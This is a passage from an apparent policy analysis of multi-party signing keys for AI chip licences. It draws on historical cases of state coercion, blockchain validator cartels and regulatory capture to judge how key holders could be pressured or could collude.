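| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Refusing to sign is also easier for a frightened government to explain than signing a harmful ruleset, which is a visible act. A government that withholds its signature can say it needs more time.

The model treats each holder separately, although a coercer seldom has the means to punish everyone. Suppose six identical holders each value refusing at $10 billion, and the coercer can inflict a $35 billion loss on only one holder. It picks that holder at random from those who refuse. A holder that refuses alone expects to lose $35 billion, so it gives in. If all six refuse, each expects to lose about $5.8 billion, so they hold out. A holder will refuse only if it expects at least three others to refuse too.

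The coercer can break this solidarity by announcing the order in which it will punish holders that refuse. The first holder on the list faces a certain loss if it refuses, so it signs. The second predicts this and knows it is next, so it signs too, and so on down to the last. A coercer that can punish only one holder can therefore get all six to sign. However, a holder that would rather be punished than sign uses up that punishment and protects everyone after it on the list, so the coercer would put a holder like China last.

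### Hubs that a state can close or watch

Great powers can often threaten to cut others off from a widely used network. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such networks arise. Banks, for example, prefer the payment system that most other banks already use, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

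A state can use a hub to deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or to collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. The second name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch many people.

To collect data through a network or cut other countries off from it, a state needs legal or physical authority over a central hub. It also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. The United States, for instance, could make internet companies hand over data but had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off. The oil market has so many sellers that no state controls a hub. Where several states share authority over a hub, they may have to act together.

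A chip licensing system would deliberately create a chokepoint. It could also allow surveillance, because whoever runs the licensing server might learn from renewal requests how many chips each data centre uses. Splitting the signing key does not split access to that server or remove the other hubs in the supply chain. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 70% to 95%. A government with authority over Nvidia could order a change to the hardware before any key holder signed anything.

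### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 it refused to let an international body that combats money laundering search its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data and SWIFT gave in. It was poorly placed to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia.

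The campaign to cut Iran off from SWIFT began in January 2012 with a letter to SWIFT from the pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran. On 2 February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, and reconnection became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear deal.

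In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and demanded that SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks again. This time the EU objected, but SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

Farrell and Newman think the United States might have struggled to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT in 2012 if Europe had united against it. In 2018 it succeeded despite European objections. SWIFT was subject to European law, but the banks that owned it needed dollars. A key-holding institution in a neutral country could be in the same position if its staff, bank or suppliers depended on the coercer.

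### Dutch export licences

The United States has pressured the Netherlands over a different hub, ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export one to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in July 2019 they gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on its possible consequences. The licence had expired a few weeks earlier, and the government did not renew it.

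In October 2022 the United States restricted its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. They agreed in principle in January 2023. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology than its extreme ultraviolet machines. The United States soon claimed authority over exports of some less advanced models too, because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing requirement to those models.

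Dutch ministers said they were protecting national security, and the intelligence report may have persuaded them, so it is hard to separate coercion from agreement. But Washington could restrict some machines without Dutch agreement because they contained American parts. Washington would have similar leverage over a key holder whose signing device had American components. The pressure also worked gradually, through a series of decisions to withhold licences. A key holder could likewise move from delaying one renewal to refusing renewals as a matter of policy.

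### The shipping vote of October 2025

The clearest recent case of threats before an international vote comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. Its Net-Zero Framework would set a fuel standard for ships and charge for their emissions. In April 2025, 63 member states voted to approve the draft. Observers expected those states to hold firm and others to join them when formal adoption came up in October, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily.

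The American threats became more specific over six months. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) traces them from 9 April, when the United States left the talks and said it might take "reciprocal measures". In August, four members of the US cabinet promised in a joint statement to retaliate against the framework's supporters (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). A week before the October decision, the administration listed possible penalties, including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials.

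Diplomats also described private threats. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek spoke to nine of them for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors would no longer be able to go ashore at American ports, and Caribbean diplomats were told that they might be unable to enter the United States. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports that European negotiators were also threatened, some with the loss of relatives' visas. The US government acknowledged derailing the deal but denied intimidating diplomats or making personal threats.

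DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) records that on 17 October, 57 states voted to adjourn for a year and 49 voted to continue. If four of the 57 had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie. Protothema's *Discussion on new green shipping transition measures postponed for a year* (2025) counts 135 states entitled to vote, so 29 took neither side. These included Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries and broke with the EU's common position.

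Forty-nine states voted to continue, 14 fewer than the 63 that voted for the draft in April. Threats cannot explain the whole difference, because the two votes were on different questions and a state might support the framework but still want more time. Saudi Arabia opposed the charge for its own reasons, and a State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that American and Saudi opposition had helped governments that already had doubts to vote against it. But the threats did not have to change many votes, because adopting the framework required two-thirds of the treaty parties voting. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, 36 could have blocked it.

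In May 2026 the State Department claimed in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026) that the United States had forced the IMO to consider alternatives. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework survived another round of talks in September largely intact. But member states put off the decision again on 4 December, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

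They agreed instead on the outline of a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an option that would let companies invest in cleaner shipping for profit instead of paying into a common fund. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. In *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Gao (2026) reports that the IMO secretary-general said forcing a vote at the expense of unity could have made the rules harder to implement. A one-year adjournment thus reopened the substance of the deal, although most members still supported the original.

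Chip key holders would be fewer than the IMO's members, so a coercer could concentrate its threats. They would probably also care more about their decisions than many states cared about a shipping charge. The threats to individuals apply more directly to key holders, because an official may give in to a personal threat or bribe that would not move the state.

### The dual key in Bosnia

Even a weak coercer can succeed if it needs only one key holder to refuse. In 1993 the UN Security Council authorised air power to support peacekeepers in Bosnia's "safe areas", towns under UN protection. NATO had the aircraft, and the UN had lightly armed troops on the ground. Under their "dual key" arrangement, both organisations had to approve an air strike, which made it a 2-of-2 system. Civilian officials controlled the UN's key.

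NATO bombed Bosnian Serb ammunition depots on 25 and 26 May 1995. Bosnian Serb forces responded by taking hundreds of peacekeepers hostage and chaining some to likely targets. The strikes stopped, and the Serbs released the last hostages in June. In July they attacked the safe area of Srebrenica. Dutch peacekeepers repeatedly asked for air support, but little arrived before the town fell on 11 July. When the Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, the Dutch government asked for the strikes to end. Serb forces then murdered more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys.

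A 1999 UN report on the fall of Srebrenica listed fear of reprisals among the reasons the UN was reluctant to use air power. UN officials also worried about joining the war on one side and disrupting humanitarian aid, so the hostages were not the only cause.

In late July the UN moved its key from civilian officials to its military commander in the region, General Bernard Janvier. It also withdrew peacekeepers from exposed positions. After a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market on 28 August, General Rupert Smith turned the UN key in Janvier's absence, and NATO began a sustained bombing campaign two days later.

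The change of key holder probably made the decision faster, but it came with two other changes that should also matter under the coercion model. Withdrawing the troops reduced the loss the Serbs could threaten, and the massacre had raised the value of holding out. Giving the key to a commander whose soldiers were still chained to targets might have achieved much less. For chip keys, the equivalent of withdrawing the peacekeepers would be keeping a holder's staff, money and essential suppliers out of a likely coercer's reach.

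### Commanding a firm or an official at home

A state has less need to make threats abroad if the key holder is subject to its own law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said that complying required it to disable both models abruptly for every customer.

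Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. The controls had lasted 18 days. A chip with a one-week licence that needed a signature from a firm under a similar order would have stopped working long before the order ended. The American order concerned access to models, and nobody has tested whether a court would let a government compel a cryptographic signature. But a firm that challenged such an order would probably have to obey it while the case continued. An order aimed only at foreign customers could also cut off domestic ones if the firm could not separate them quickly, as happened with the American order.

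A home state can reach individuals even more easily. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, and a vice-minister of public security in China. He travelled from France to China in late September 2018 and disappeared. On 7 October China announced that its anti-corruption authority was investigating him. Interpol received his resignation the same day, accepted it, and elected a South Korean successor in November. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife says the case was political.

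Meng's case shows that an international office gives little protection to an official who returns home. It does not show a state coercing an official into a decision at an international body, because China is not known to have wanted a particular decision from Meng as president, and Interpol's secretary-general, not its president, runs the organisation from day to day.

When a key belongs to a government, the official who holds it is normally supposed to follow that government's instructions. Government control over a key holder is a failure if the designers counted on the holder's independent judgement. Seven respected scientists from seven countries, for example, would offer little protection against a government that could detain its own scientist or the scientist's family.

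### Threats that fail and threats that rebound

Many states did not give in to the American threats at the shipping talks. The IMO's secretary-general told AFP (via SpaceDaily) that he had not experienced such a meeting in his 28 years there. Even a determined great power therefore does not sway every state, but it may not need every state to get what it wants.

Retaliation can also make a threat too damaging to carry out. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands had restricted exports under American pressure and then retreated from a separate measure under Chinese pressure. A middle-sized state with a chip key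 could face opposing demands from the two powers and might yield to either.

In the coercion model, a promise by a holder's allies to retaliate makes punishment less likely and so reduces the threatened loss. The EU adopted an anti-coercion law in 2023 that allows joint countermeasures when another country tries to coerce a member state. The law may help against tariffs, which the EU can answer with its own, but it would help less against a private threat to cancel one diplomat's visa, especially if the diplomat is afraid to report it.

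### Leaving for other suppliers

Coercion also gives its targets a reason to leave the network. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay only while the benefits exceed the costs, and they think America's European allies are the most likely to be able to build alternatives. But leaving can take years. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom created INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran outside the dollar system. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

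In the coercion model, an ally can resist a chip cutoff if it can buy enough of the chips elsewhere. Suppose the invented threats against the three American allies consisted entirely of cutting off chips, and the damage fell in proportion to the share each ally could replace. The United Kingdom would hold out if it could replace more than 56% of the chips, Japan more than 70% and the Netherlands more than 75%. Europe is far from being able to do this. Kellerman cites a forecast that the EU will have 11.7% of world chip manufacturing by 2030, short of its 20% target, and manufacturing chips does not by itself provide an alternative to Nvidia's designs.

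The mere suspicion of a remote off-switch can encourage buyers to leave. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers. Over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so security may have been partly a pretext.

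Kellerman argues that even American allies might reject chips that Washington could disable. He compares them to the F-35 fighter jet, which has no known kill switch but depends on American maintenance, software and intelligence. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly advises American partners to diversify, so that no single actor controls every layer of their AI systems. Sharing the keys might ease these fears, but only if allies believed that the United States could not coerce enough of the other holders.

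States can limit coercion by leaving the shared-key system, but this reduces safety. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored systems. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. This evidence concerns export controls rather than shared keys, but the incentive would be similar. A state that bought unlicensed chips to escape a coerced quorum would also escape all the rules that the quorum had signed for good reasons.

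### Hiding, dispersing or destroying key shares

A government could keep secret which of its officials held the key share and where they worked. This would help against kidnapping and threats to foreign relatives, because a coercer cannot easily threaten an official it cannot identify. The coercer would still know which government to pressure, and the official's own state would presumably know whom to detain.

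Spreading a key share across several sites mainly protects it against seizure. A holder could use Shamir's method to divide its share again so that any two of three sites could reconstruct it. A raid on one site would then neither reveal nor destroy the share. But a site abroad is within reach of that country's courts and police, as SWIFT's data centre in Virginia was. Splitting the share also doesn't prevent a holder that can instruct all three sites from giving in to a threat.

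Holders can also refresh their shares without changing the key, so that a coercer cannot collect them slowly over several years. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret was 7 and the holders' shares were 10, 2 and 5, the values of 7 + 3x modulo 11. The holders refresh these shares by adding the values of a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6, and any two of them still combine to give 7. If a coercer took holder 1's old share, 10, and later took holder 3's new share, 6, the weights from that example would give 7·10 + 5·6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, not 7. Refreshing works only if honest holders erase their old shares, and it cannot stop a coercer who obtains k shares in the same period.

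Destroying a share offers stronger protection against a forced signature, because no threat can make a holder use a share it no longer has. In the invented example, the United States had four signatures and needed one more from Brazil, India or China. If Brazil and India destroyed their shares, only China could supply the fifth. But the coercer has to believe the share is gone, and a holder cannot easily prove it kept no copy.

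Destroying shares also helps anyone who wants to prevent signatures. With two of seven shares gone and a threshold of five, each remaining holder has a veto. If a third holder destroyed its share, nobody could sign again, and time-limited licences would expire. A coercer that wanted a general shutdown would therefore need to frighten only three holders into destroying their shares to protect themselves.

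## Concentration and cartels among blockchain validators

Key holders may also collude without any outside threat or bribe, because acting together benefits them. Public blockchains are the best place to observe this, because the people who run their validators jointly decide which transactions count, compete for real money, and cast votes that anyone can inspect. Ethereum's community has also argued publicly and at length about whether one group of validators had grown too large.

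### What a third, a half or two-thirds of the stake can do

In Ethereum's proof-of-stake system, anyone who deposits, or "stakes", at least 32 ether (the network's currency) can run a validator. Every 12 seconds, the software picks one validator at random to propose a block of transactions. Other validators vote on the block, and each vote is weighted by the ether its validator has staked. Once validators with two-thirds of the staked ether have voted for a block, the software treats it as permanent, or "final".

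The counting rules for key holders also apply to validators if each percentage point of stake counts as one key. With 100 keys and a threshold of 67, a bloc of 34 can block every decision. Any two quorums share at least 34 keys, so the same bloc could also finalise two conflicting histories. The guide *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes these powers and the greater powers that come with more stake.

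| Share of stake | What a bloc with that share can do |
|---|---|
| Just over one-third | Stop blocks from becoming final; finalise two conflicting histories if it also controls when messages reach other validators |
| Over one-half | Decide which blocks the chain keeps, and so leave out or reorder transactions |
| Two-thirds | Finalise any valid history alone, including one that replaces the past |

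Even validators with two-thirds of the stake can't create ether or empty a stranger's account, because every computer on the network checks that the owner signed each transaction. A chip that accepts any ruleset with enough signatures doesn't check anything beyond those signatures.

Ethereum punishes some misconduct automatically. A validator that votes for two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. The loss grows with the number of validators that do it at the same time, so a bloc with 34% of the stake would lose its entire deposit if it split the chain. Validators that stop voting are subject to an "inactivity leak", which drains their deposits until they hold less than a third of the total and the others can finalise blocks again.

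Buying enough stake to attack would be very expensive, so the realistic way to gain a large share is to control ether that belongs to other people. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) puts the total stake at the end of September at 43.8 million ether, or 35.9% of all ether. A newcomer would have to add 21.9 million to hold a third of the enlarged total. That would cost about $52 billion at late-October prices, and the purchase would push the price up. Reaching two-thirds would take 87.6 million, which is more than all the unstaked ether.

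### Why stake gathers in a few hands

Running a validator requires 32 ether, which cost about $75,000 in late October, and a computer that stays online around the clock, so many people use a pool instead. Lido, the largest, accepts any amount and passes it to professional operators. Depositors receive stETH, a token they can sell or borrow against while their ether stays staked. The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2* quotes the economist Marco Di Maggio, who expects only a few such pools to survive because a widely used token is easier to sell and more useful as collateral, which attracts more users.

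Large operators also have operating advantages. They spread the cost of their engineers over more validators, and they propose two blocks in a row more often, which gives them more ways to profit from the order of transactions. An operator with 1% of the stake proposes both blocks in a successive pair once in 10,000 times, while an operator with 25% does so once in 16, so 25 times the stake brings 625 times as many of these opportunities.

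Large owners often delegate the running of their validators too. Lido (2026) told its token holders in May that Bitmine, a company that accumulates ether, and the asset manager Grayscale had each staked large amounts through a handful of operators. Operators also share software. The Ethereum guide warns that a bug in the program most validators run could lead honest validators to finalise a false history, much as Liquid's signers approved a false withdrawal.

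### Counting pools, operators or owners

Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026) gives these shares of all staked ether on 30 June 2026.

| Name | Type | Share (%) | Change since start of year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | Pool | 21.2 | −2.75 |
| Bitmine | Owner | 11.5 | +10.06 |
| Coinbase | Exchange | 10.9 | −0.58 |
| Binance | Exchange | 7.9 | −1.22 |
| Ether.fi | Pool | 4.1 | −1.79 |
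| Figment | Operator | 3.7 | −0.48 |
| Kraken | Exchange | 3.4 | −0.26 |
| Grayscale | Owner, staking through Coinbase | 3.1 | −0.05 |

If each row is one party, it takes three to hold more than a third, because the two largest, Lido and Bitmine, together hold 32.7%. But Grayscale stakes through Coinbase, and adding its share to Coinbase's gives 14.0%. Lido and Coinbase then hold more than a third between them.

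Lido, however, runs no validators. According to Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), it uses about 700 operators, of which 34 professional ones run some 88% of its stake. Those 34 average roughly 0.55% of all staked ether each. If Lido's operators act independently, the smallest group that controls a third of all staked ether is Coinbase, Bitmine and Binance, which together barely reach that share.

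Whether to measure concentration by operators, pools or owners depends on the danger. A police raid or software fault affects operators, because they have the machines. A scheme to exploit users could start with whoever governs a pool, because they choose its operators. Owners matter because they can move their ether elsewhere, though an exchange's customers may not know how the exchange uses it.

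Estimates also vary by source. Will Shannon, who oversees Lido's relations with its operators, told Sandmark that three of Lido's competitors, the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Kraken, together hold around 30%, and that this worries him more than Lido's size. In Lido's own table, their combined share is 22.2%, or 25.3% with Grayscale.

Shares of staked ether can change fast. Bitmine's share rose from less than 2% to 11.5% in six months, and EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had 5.2 million ether staked by 25 October, about 12% of the total staked in September.

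### Danny Ryan's case against a dominant pool

In May 2022 Lido had slightly over 30% of the stake and had briefly passed a third. Danny Ryan, then a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, argued in *The Risks of LSD* that any such pool becomes a cartel if it grows large enough, however well its designers build it. (LSD stands for "liquid staking derivative", a token such as stETH.) His argument depends on how the pool decides which operators to keep.

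If people choose the operators, they can dismiss any that refuse to censor transactions or exploit users. Operators who leave would then lose the extra profits. A regulator that wanted to censor transactions would also have an obvious group to approach.

If a program decides instead, it needs some measure of performance. Ryan expects it to compare operators' profits, because profits vary too much over time for a fixed target. Suppose it expels anyone who earns 10% less than the average, and some operators adopt an abusive technique that earns them 30% more. Once half of all operators use it, the average is 15% above an honest operator's earnings. Honest operators are then 13% below average and are expelled from the pool, so the rule rewards abuse even if nobody orders it.

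Ryan advised investors not to put money into any pool with more than 25% of the stake. He thought they were at risk too, because Ethereum's users might respond to a cartel by destroying the cartel's deposits.

### Lido's answer and its vote

Fortune (2022) reports that the Lido developer Vasiliy Shapovalov opposed a cap on Lido's share of the stake, since part of Lido's purpose was to stop exchanges from dominating. Shapovalov's *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* opened a debate covering both sides. Lido then had more than 20 operators, each with under 2% of the stake. Its defenders also pointed out that Lido could not take ether away from an operator that disobeyed, because Ethereum did not yet allow withdrawals. Shapovalov wanted to limit the powers of Lido's governors rather than its size.

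Those governors are the owners of a separate token, LDO. According to the debate's summary, 100 wallets held about 95% of LDO, and a vote needed only 5% of the tokens to take part. Buying 5% would have cost around $60 million, while the pool held close to $10 billion.

In June 2022, LDO owners voted on whether Lido should consider limiting itself. After four days, The Defiant reported that less than 0.5% of the votes were in favour, and Eridian confirms in *Why doesn't Lido self-limit?* that the proposal failed. Some competitors, including Rocket Pool, promised to limit themselves, often to 22%. LDO owners had a financial interest in Lido's growth, so their vote is poor evidence about the danger that growth posed to others.

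One of Lido's defences no longer applies. Ethereum has allowed withdrawals since April 2023, and an upgrade in May 2025 lets whoever controls a validator's withdrawals force it to leave. A pool can therefore threaten its operators more credibly than in 2022.

Lido has also limited its governors' power. In mid-2025 it adopted "dual governance", which lets stETH holders delay a decision by locking up tokens worth 1% of the pool. If they lock up 10%, the decision has to wait until the objectors have withdrawn their ether. Ryan had doubted that a depositors' veto would protect Ethereum's other users, since depositors might not mind censorship. He also warned that slow changes would alarm too few of them. In early 2027 Lido plans to launch a market that assigns ether to operators by performance, cost and decentralisation. Whether the market recreates Ryan's automatic cartel depends largely on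 how Lido measures performance.

Lido's share is now below Ryan's limit without any cap, and nobody has shown that its operators acted as a cartel when its share was near a third. Shannon argues that they never would, because halting Ethereum would hurt stETH holders and operators most. That is a good reason to doubt a deliberate shutdown, but a weaker reason to doubt quiet abuses that make the pool richer.

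### When a cartel lasts

Counting stake shows which validators could form a cartel, but not whether they would keep cooperating. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* similarly argues that, to be secure, a network anyone can join needs an economic case that attacks cost too much, as well as a limit on how many participants can misbehave.

Economists model a cartel as a repeated game. In the standard version, members cooperate until one cheats, and then never again. Each member earns πC per period while everyone cooperates. A member that cheats earns πD until the others find out, and πP per period afterwards. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar due next period is worth to a member today. It is lower if members doubt that the cartel will last that long.

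Cooperating for ever is worth πC/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth πD + δπP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πP).

Suppose several large validators agree to exclude a rival exchange's transactions, and each makes $10 million a month while the agreement holds. A validator that secretly includes the transactions and collects the fees makes $16 million that month. After the cartel collapses, each makes $4 million a month. The agreement can last if δ, the present value of a dollar received next month, is at least (16 − 10)/(16 − 4), or 0.5. Most businesses value next month's dollar at far more than 50 cents, so members of this cartel are fairly unlikely to defect.

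If the other members take T months to notice cheating, δ becomes δ to the power T. With δ at 0.9, perhaps because members see a 10% chance each month that new rules will end the scheme, the cartel survives if they notice within six months but not if they take seven. Members can use Ethereum's public record to see who included a forbidden transaction, so the record helps cartels as well as their critics.

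Large cartels are harder to sustain. Suppose n members share a profit equally, and a cheat can take almost all of it once, after which nobody earns anything. The condition then becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Four members need a δ of at least 0.75, and Lido's 34 main operators would need about 0.97. But a pool can dismiss the cheat and carry on without it, so the cheat's πP falls to zero while everyone else keeps earning. In the earlier example, that reduces the required δ from 0.5 to 0.375.

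Seven key holders are few enough to cooperate easily. Whether they could detect a defector would depend on the size of the coalition. If exactly five holders conspire under a threshold of five, a single refusal is obvious because no valid signature appears. With six conspirators, one could stop taking part unnoticed if the signature did not reveal who had contributed. πC and πD are harder to estimate, since a state that helps to cripple a rival's chips is not mainly after revenue. The formula also gives only the conditions under which a cartel can last, and states that could gain from a cartel may never agree to form one.

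### Winning elections with other people's tokens

On Steem, a blockchain for social media, token owners elect 20 validators, called witnesses, and a 21st place rotates among the runners-up. At least 17 of the 21 must agree to change the rules. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem. Steemit owned about a fifth of the tokens and had promised not to vote with them. The witnesses did not trust Sun to keep that promise, so they installed software that froze those tokens.

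On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens their customers had deposited. With the help of these votes, accounts Sun supported took all 20 elected places and unfroze his tokens. After protests, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days and said they had misunderstood what they were supporting.

The voting rule let each token support up to 30 candidates with its full weight, so a side with 51% of the votes could fill all 20 places. Electing key holders this way would let a narrow majority choose all of them. What happened to the customers' tokens also shows the risk of letting a custodian hold a key for someone else. A small state might take this risk if it rented its signing servers.

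The original witnesses were also partly to blame, because they had used their quorum to disable one owner's property over what he might do with it. Aarne and Petrie fear something similar from a bloc of states.

EOS, launched in 2018, has 21 elected validators, and 15 of them had to confirm a block. That September, someone published a spreadsheet that appeared to come from Huobi, one of the validators. It listed 20 other candidates that Huobi voted for, 16 of which voted for Huobi in return, and recorded that some shared their earnings with it. Huobi denied having any financial agreements, and nobody proved the file was genuine. Huobi and those 16 would have been enough to confirm blocks if all of them had been elected, though the spreadsheet did not show them conspiring over transactions. Unlike the vote rentals on Arbitrum, trading votes needs no money, and it is easy to enforce when each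 side can look up how the other voted.

### Leaving out sanctioned transactions

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Five weeks later, Ethereum switched to proof of stake. After the switch, specialist builders assembled blocks for most validators, and intermediaries called relays offered the most profitable block to the next validator. The validator signed it before seeing the contents.

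Several relays, including the largest, run by the firm Flashbots, refused blocks that involved sanctioned addresses. On 21 November 2022, 79% of blocks came through such relays, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. Many validators used the same few suppliers, and those suppliers were worried about the same law, so the validators did not need to agree on anything.

Even so, the sanctioned transactions got through. If 79% of blocks leave a transaction out, it has a 21% chance of entering each new one, so it waits just under a minute on average. The chance that it is still waiting after 20 blocks, or four minutes, is below 1%. The validators that filtered transactions still accepted blocks from validators that didn't. If a majority had rejected those blocks, it could have kept the transactions out completely.

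By mid-February 2023 the filtering relays' share had fallen to 47%, as validators switched to other relays. But some of the filtering had moved to the builders. In January 2024 the researcher Toni Wahrstätter estimated that builders who left out sanctioned transactions were making about 72% of the blocks that passed through relays. The main legal reason to leave them out disappeared in March 2025, when the Treasury lifted the sanctions after losing in an appeals court.

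A single Ethereum validator can let a transaction through even when others refuse it, which makes transactions hard to censor. Chip licences would be similarly hard to censor if any one state could issue them. Under a five-of-seven rule, however, three states can block a licence by refusing to sign, and the owner gains nothing by waiting because no single signer can approve the request.

### Fines, newcomers and forks

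Slashing works because the validator's deposit is already inside the system and two conflicting votes are enough to prove the violation. States could put money into a fund and forfeit it for signing two conflicting rulesets, but some other institution would have to hold the fund, and a government might accept the loss to gain a lead in AI. Slashing also doesn't punish most of the conduct in this section, such as censoring a transaction or electing a friendly witness, because it involves no conflicting votes. Signing one harmful ruleset would go unpunished for the same reason.

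An inactivity leak would be dangerous with so few holders. Suppose the seven-key system dropped absent holders and required two-thirds of the rest to sign. If a cyberattack cut off India and Brazil, four of the remaining five signatures would be enough. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands could then meet the threshold without any other holder.

Newcomers can dilute a cartel on Ethereum without its permission, although at times in early 2026 they had to wait more than 70 days to start validating. A new chip key holder would need approval from the existing quorum, and a cartel would refuse it. But closed membership prevents anyone from buying a majority.

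The last resort on a blockchain is a fork, in which users copy the ledger and continue without the attackers. Opponents of Sun did this on 20 March 2020 when they created Hive, a copy of Steem that left out Steemit's tokens. The Ethereum guide says a fork would probably be painful, because some users will have profited from the attack and will resist reversing it, but that the possibility of a fork is a strong deterrent.

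Chip owners cannot copy their chips. If the public key is in permanent memory, they remain subject to whoever controls the private key until they can replace the hardware, which could take years. Designers could build in a second public key for emergencies and split the matching private key among different holders. That would allow something like a fork, but it would also create another group for a cartel to corrupt.

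## Capture of key-holding bodies by chipmakers and AI developers

A captured key-holding body misuses the keys to benefit the firms it is supposed to oversee, rather than its own members, as a cartel would. Its members may sincerely believe they are being reasonable. Chipmakers and AI developers would have strong reasons to seek influence over such a body, because a single set of rules could determine which chips sell and which models a company may train.

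If five of seven holders must approve a new restriction, a firm can block it by winning over three of them. If every approver has a veto, winning over the regulator closest to the industry is enough.

### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a restriction on AI chips would cost five firms $200 million a year each, and would protect 400 million people from a risk, a benefit worth $5 a year to each person. The public would gain $2 billion a year and the firms would lose $1 billion. But each firm has $200 million a year at stake and can afford lobbyists and engineers to make its case, while hardly anyone in the public would learn about chip firmware to secure a $5 benefit.

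Stigler pointed out that established companies often welcome regulation that keeps out competitors. A chipmaker that already sold a guarantee processor might support a rule requiring one, especially if its rivals had to license the design. Gomes warns that governance hardware controlled by a single vendor could entrench the leading firms in this way.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added a second explanation in 1991, based on what firms know and governments don't. Their model has a government, a firm and an agency that the government employs to investigate the firm. The agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it.

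Suppose several states pay a chipmaker to add a guarantee processor. The work costs either $100 million or $400 million, and only the chipmaker knows which. The states will pay $400 million unless their agency proves that the lower figure is right. If the agency finds that proof and stays silent, the chipmaker keeps the extra $300 million. It can spend this money on favours for the agency's staff, perhaps well-paid jobs later. If each dollar spent is worth 50 cents to the staff, the favours could be worth up to $150 million to them. The states would have to offer the staff a reward of that size for honest reporting.

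They could instead reduce what the chipmaker gains from silence, for example by reimbursing its audited costs. The chipmaker would then have less reason to corrupt the agency, but also less reason to keep its costs down. Laffont and Tirole find that reducing the gains from silence is the general remedy. They also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the government ignorant.

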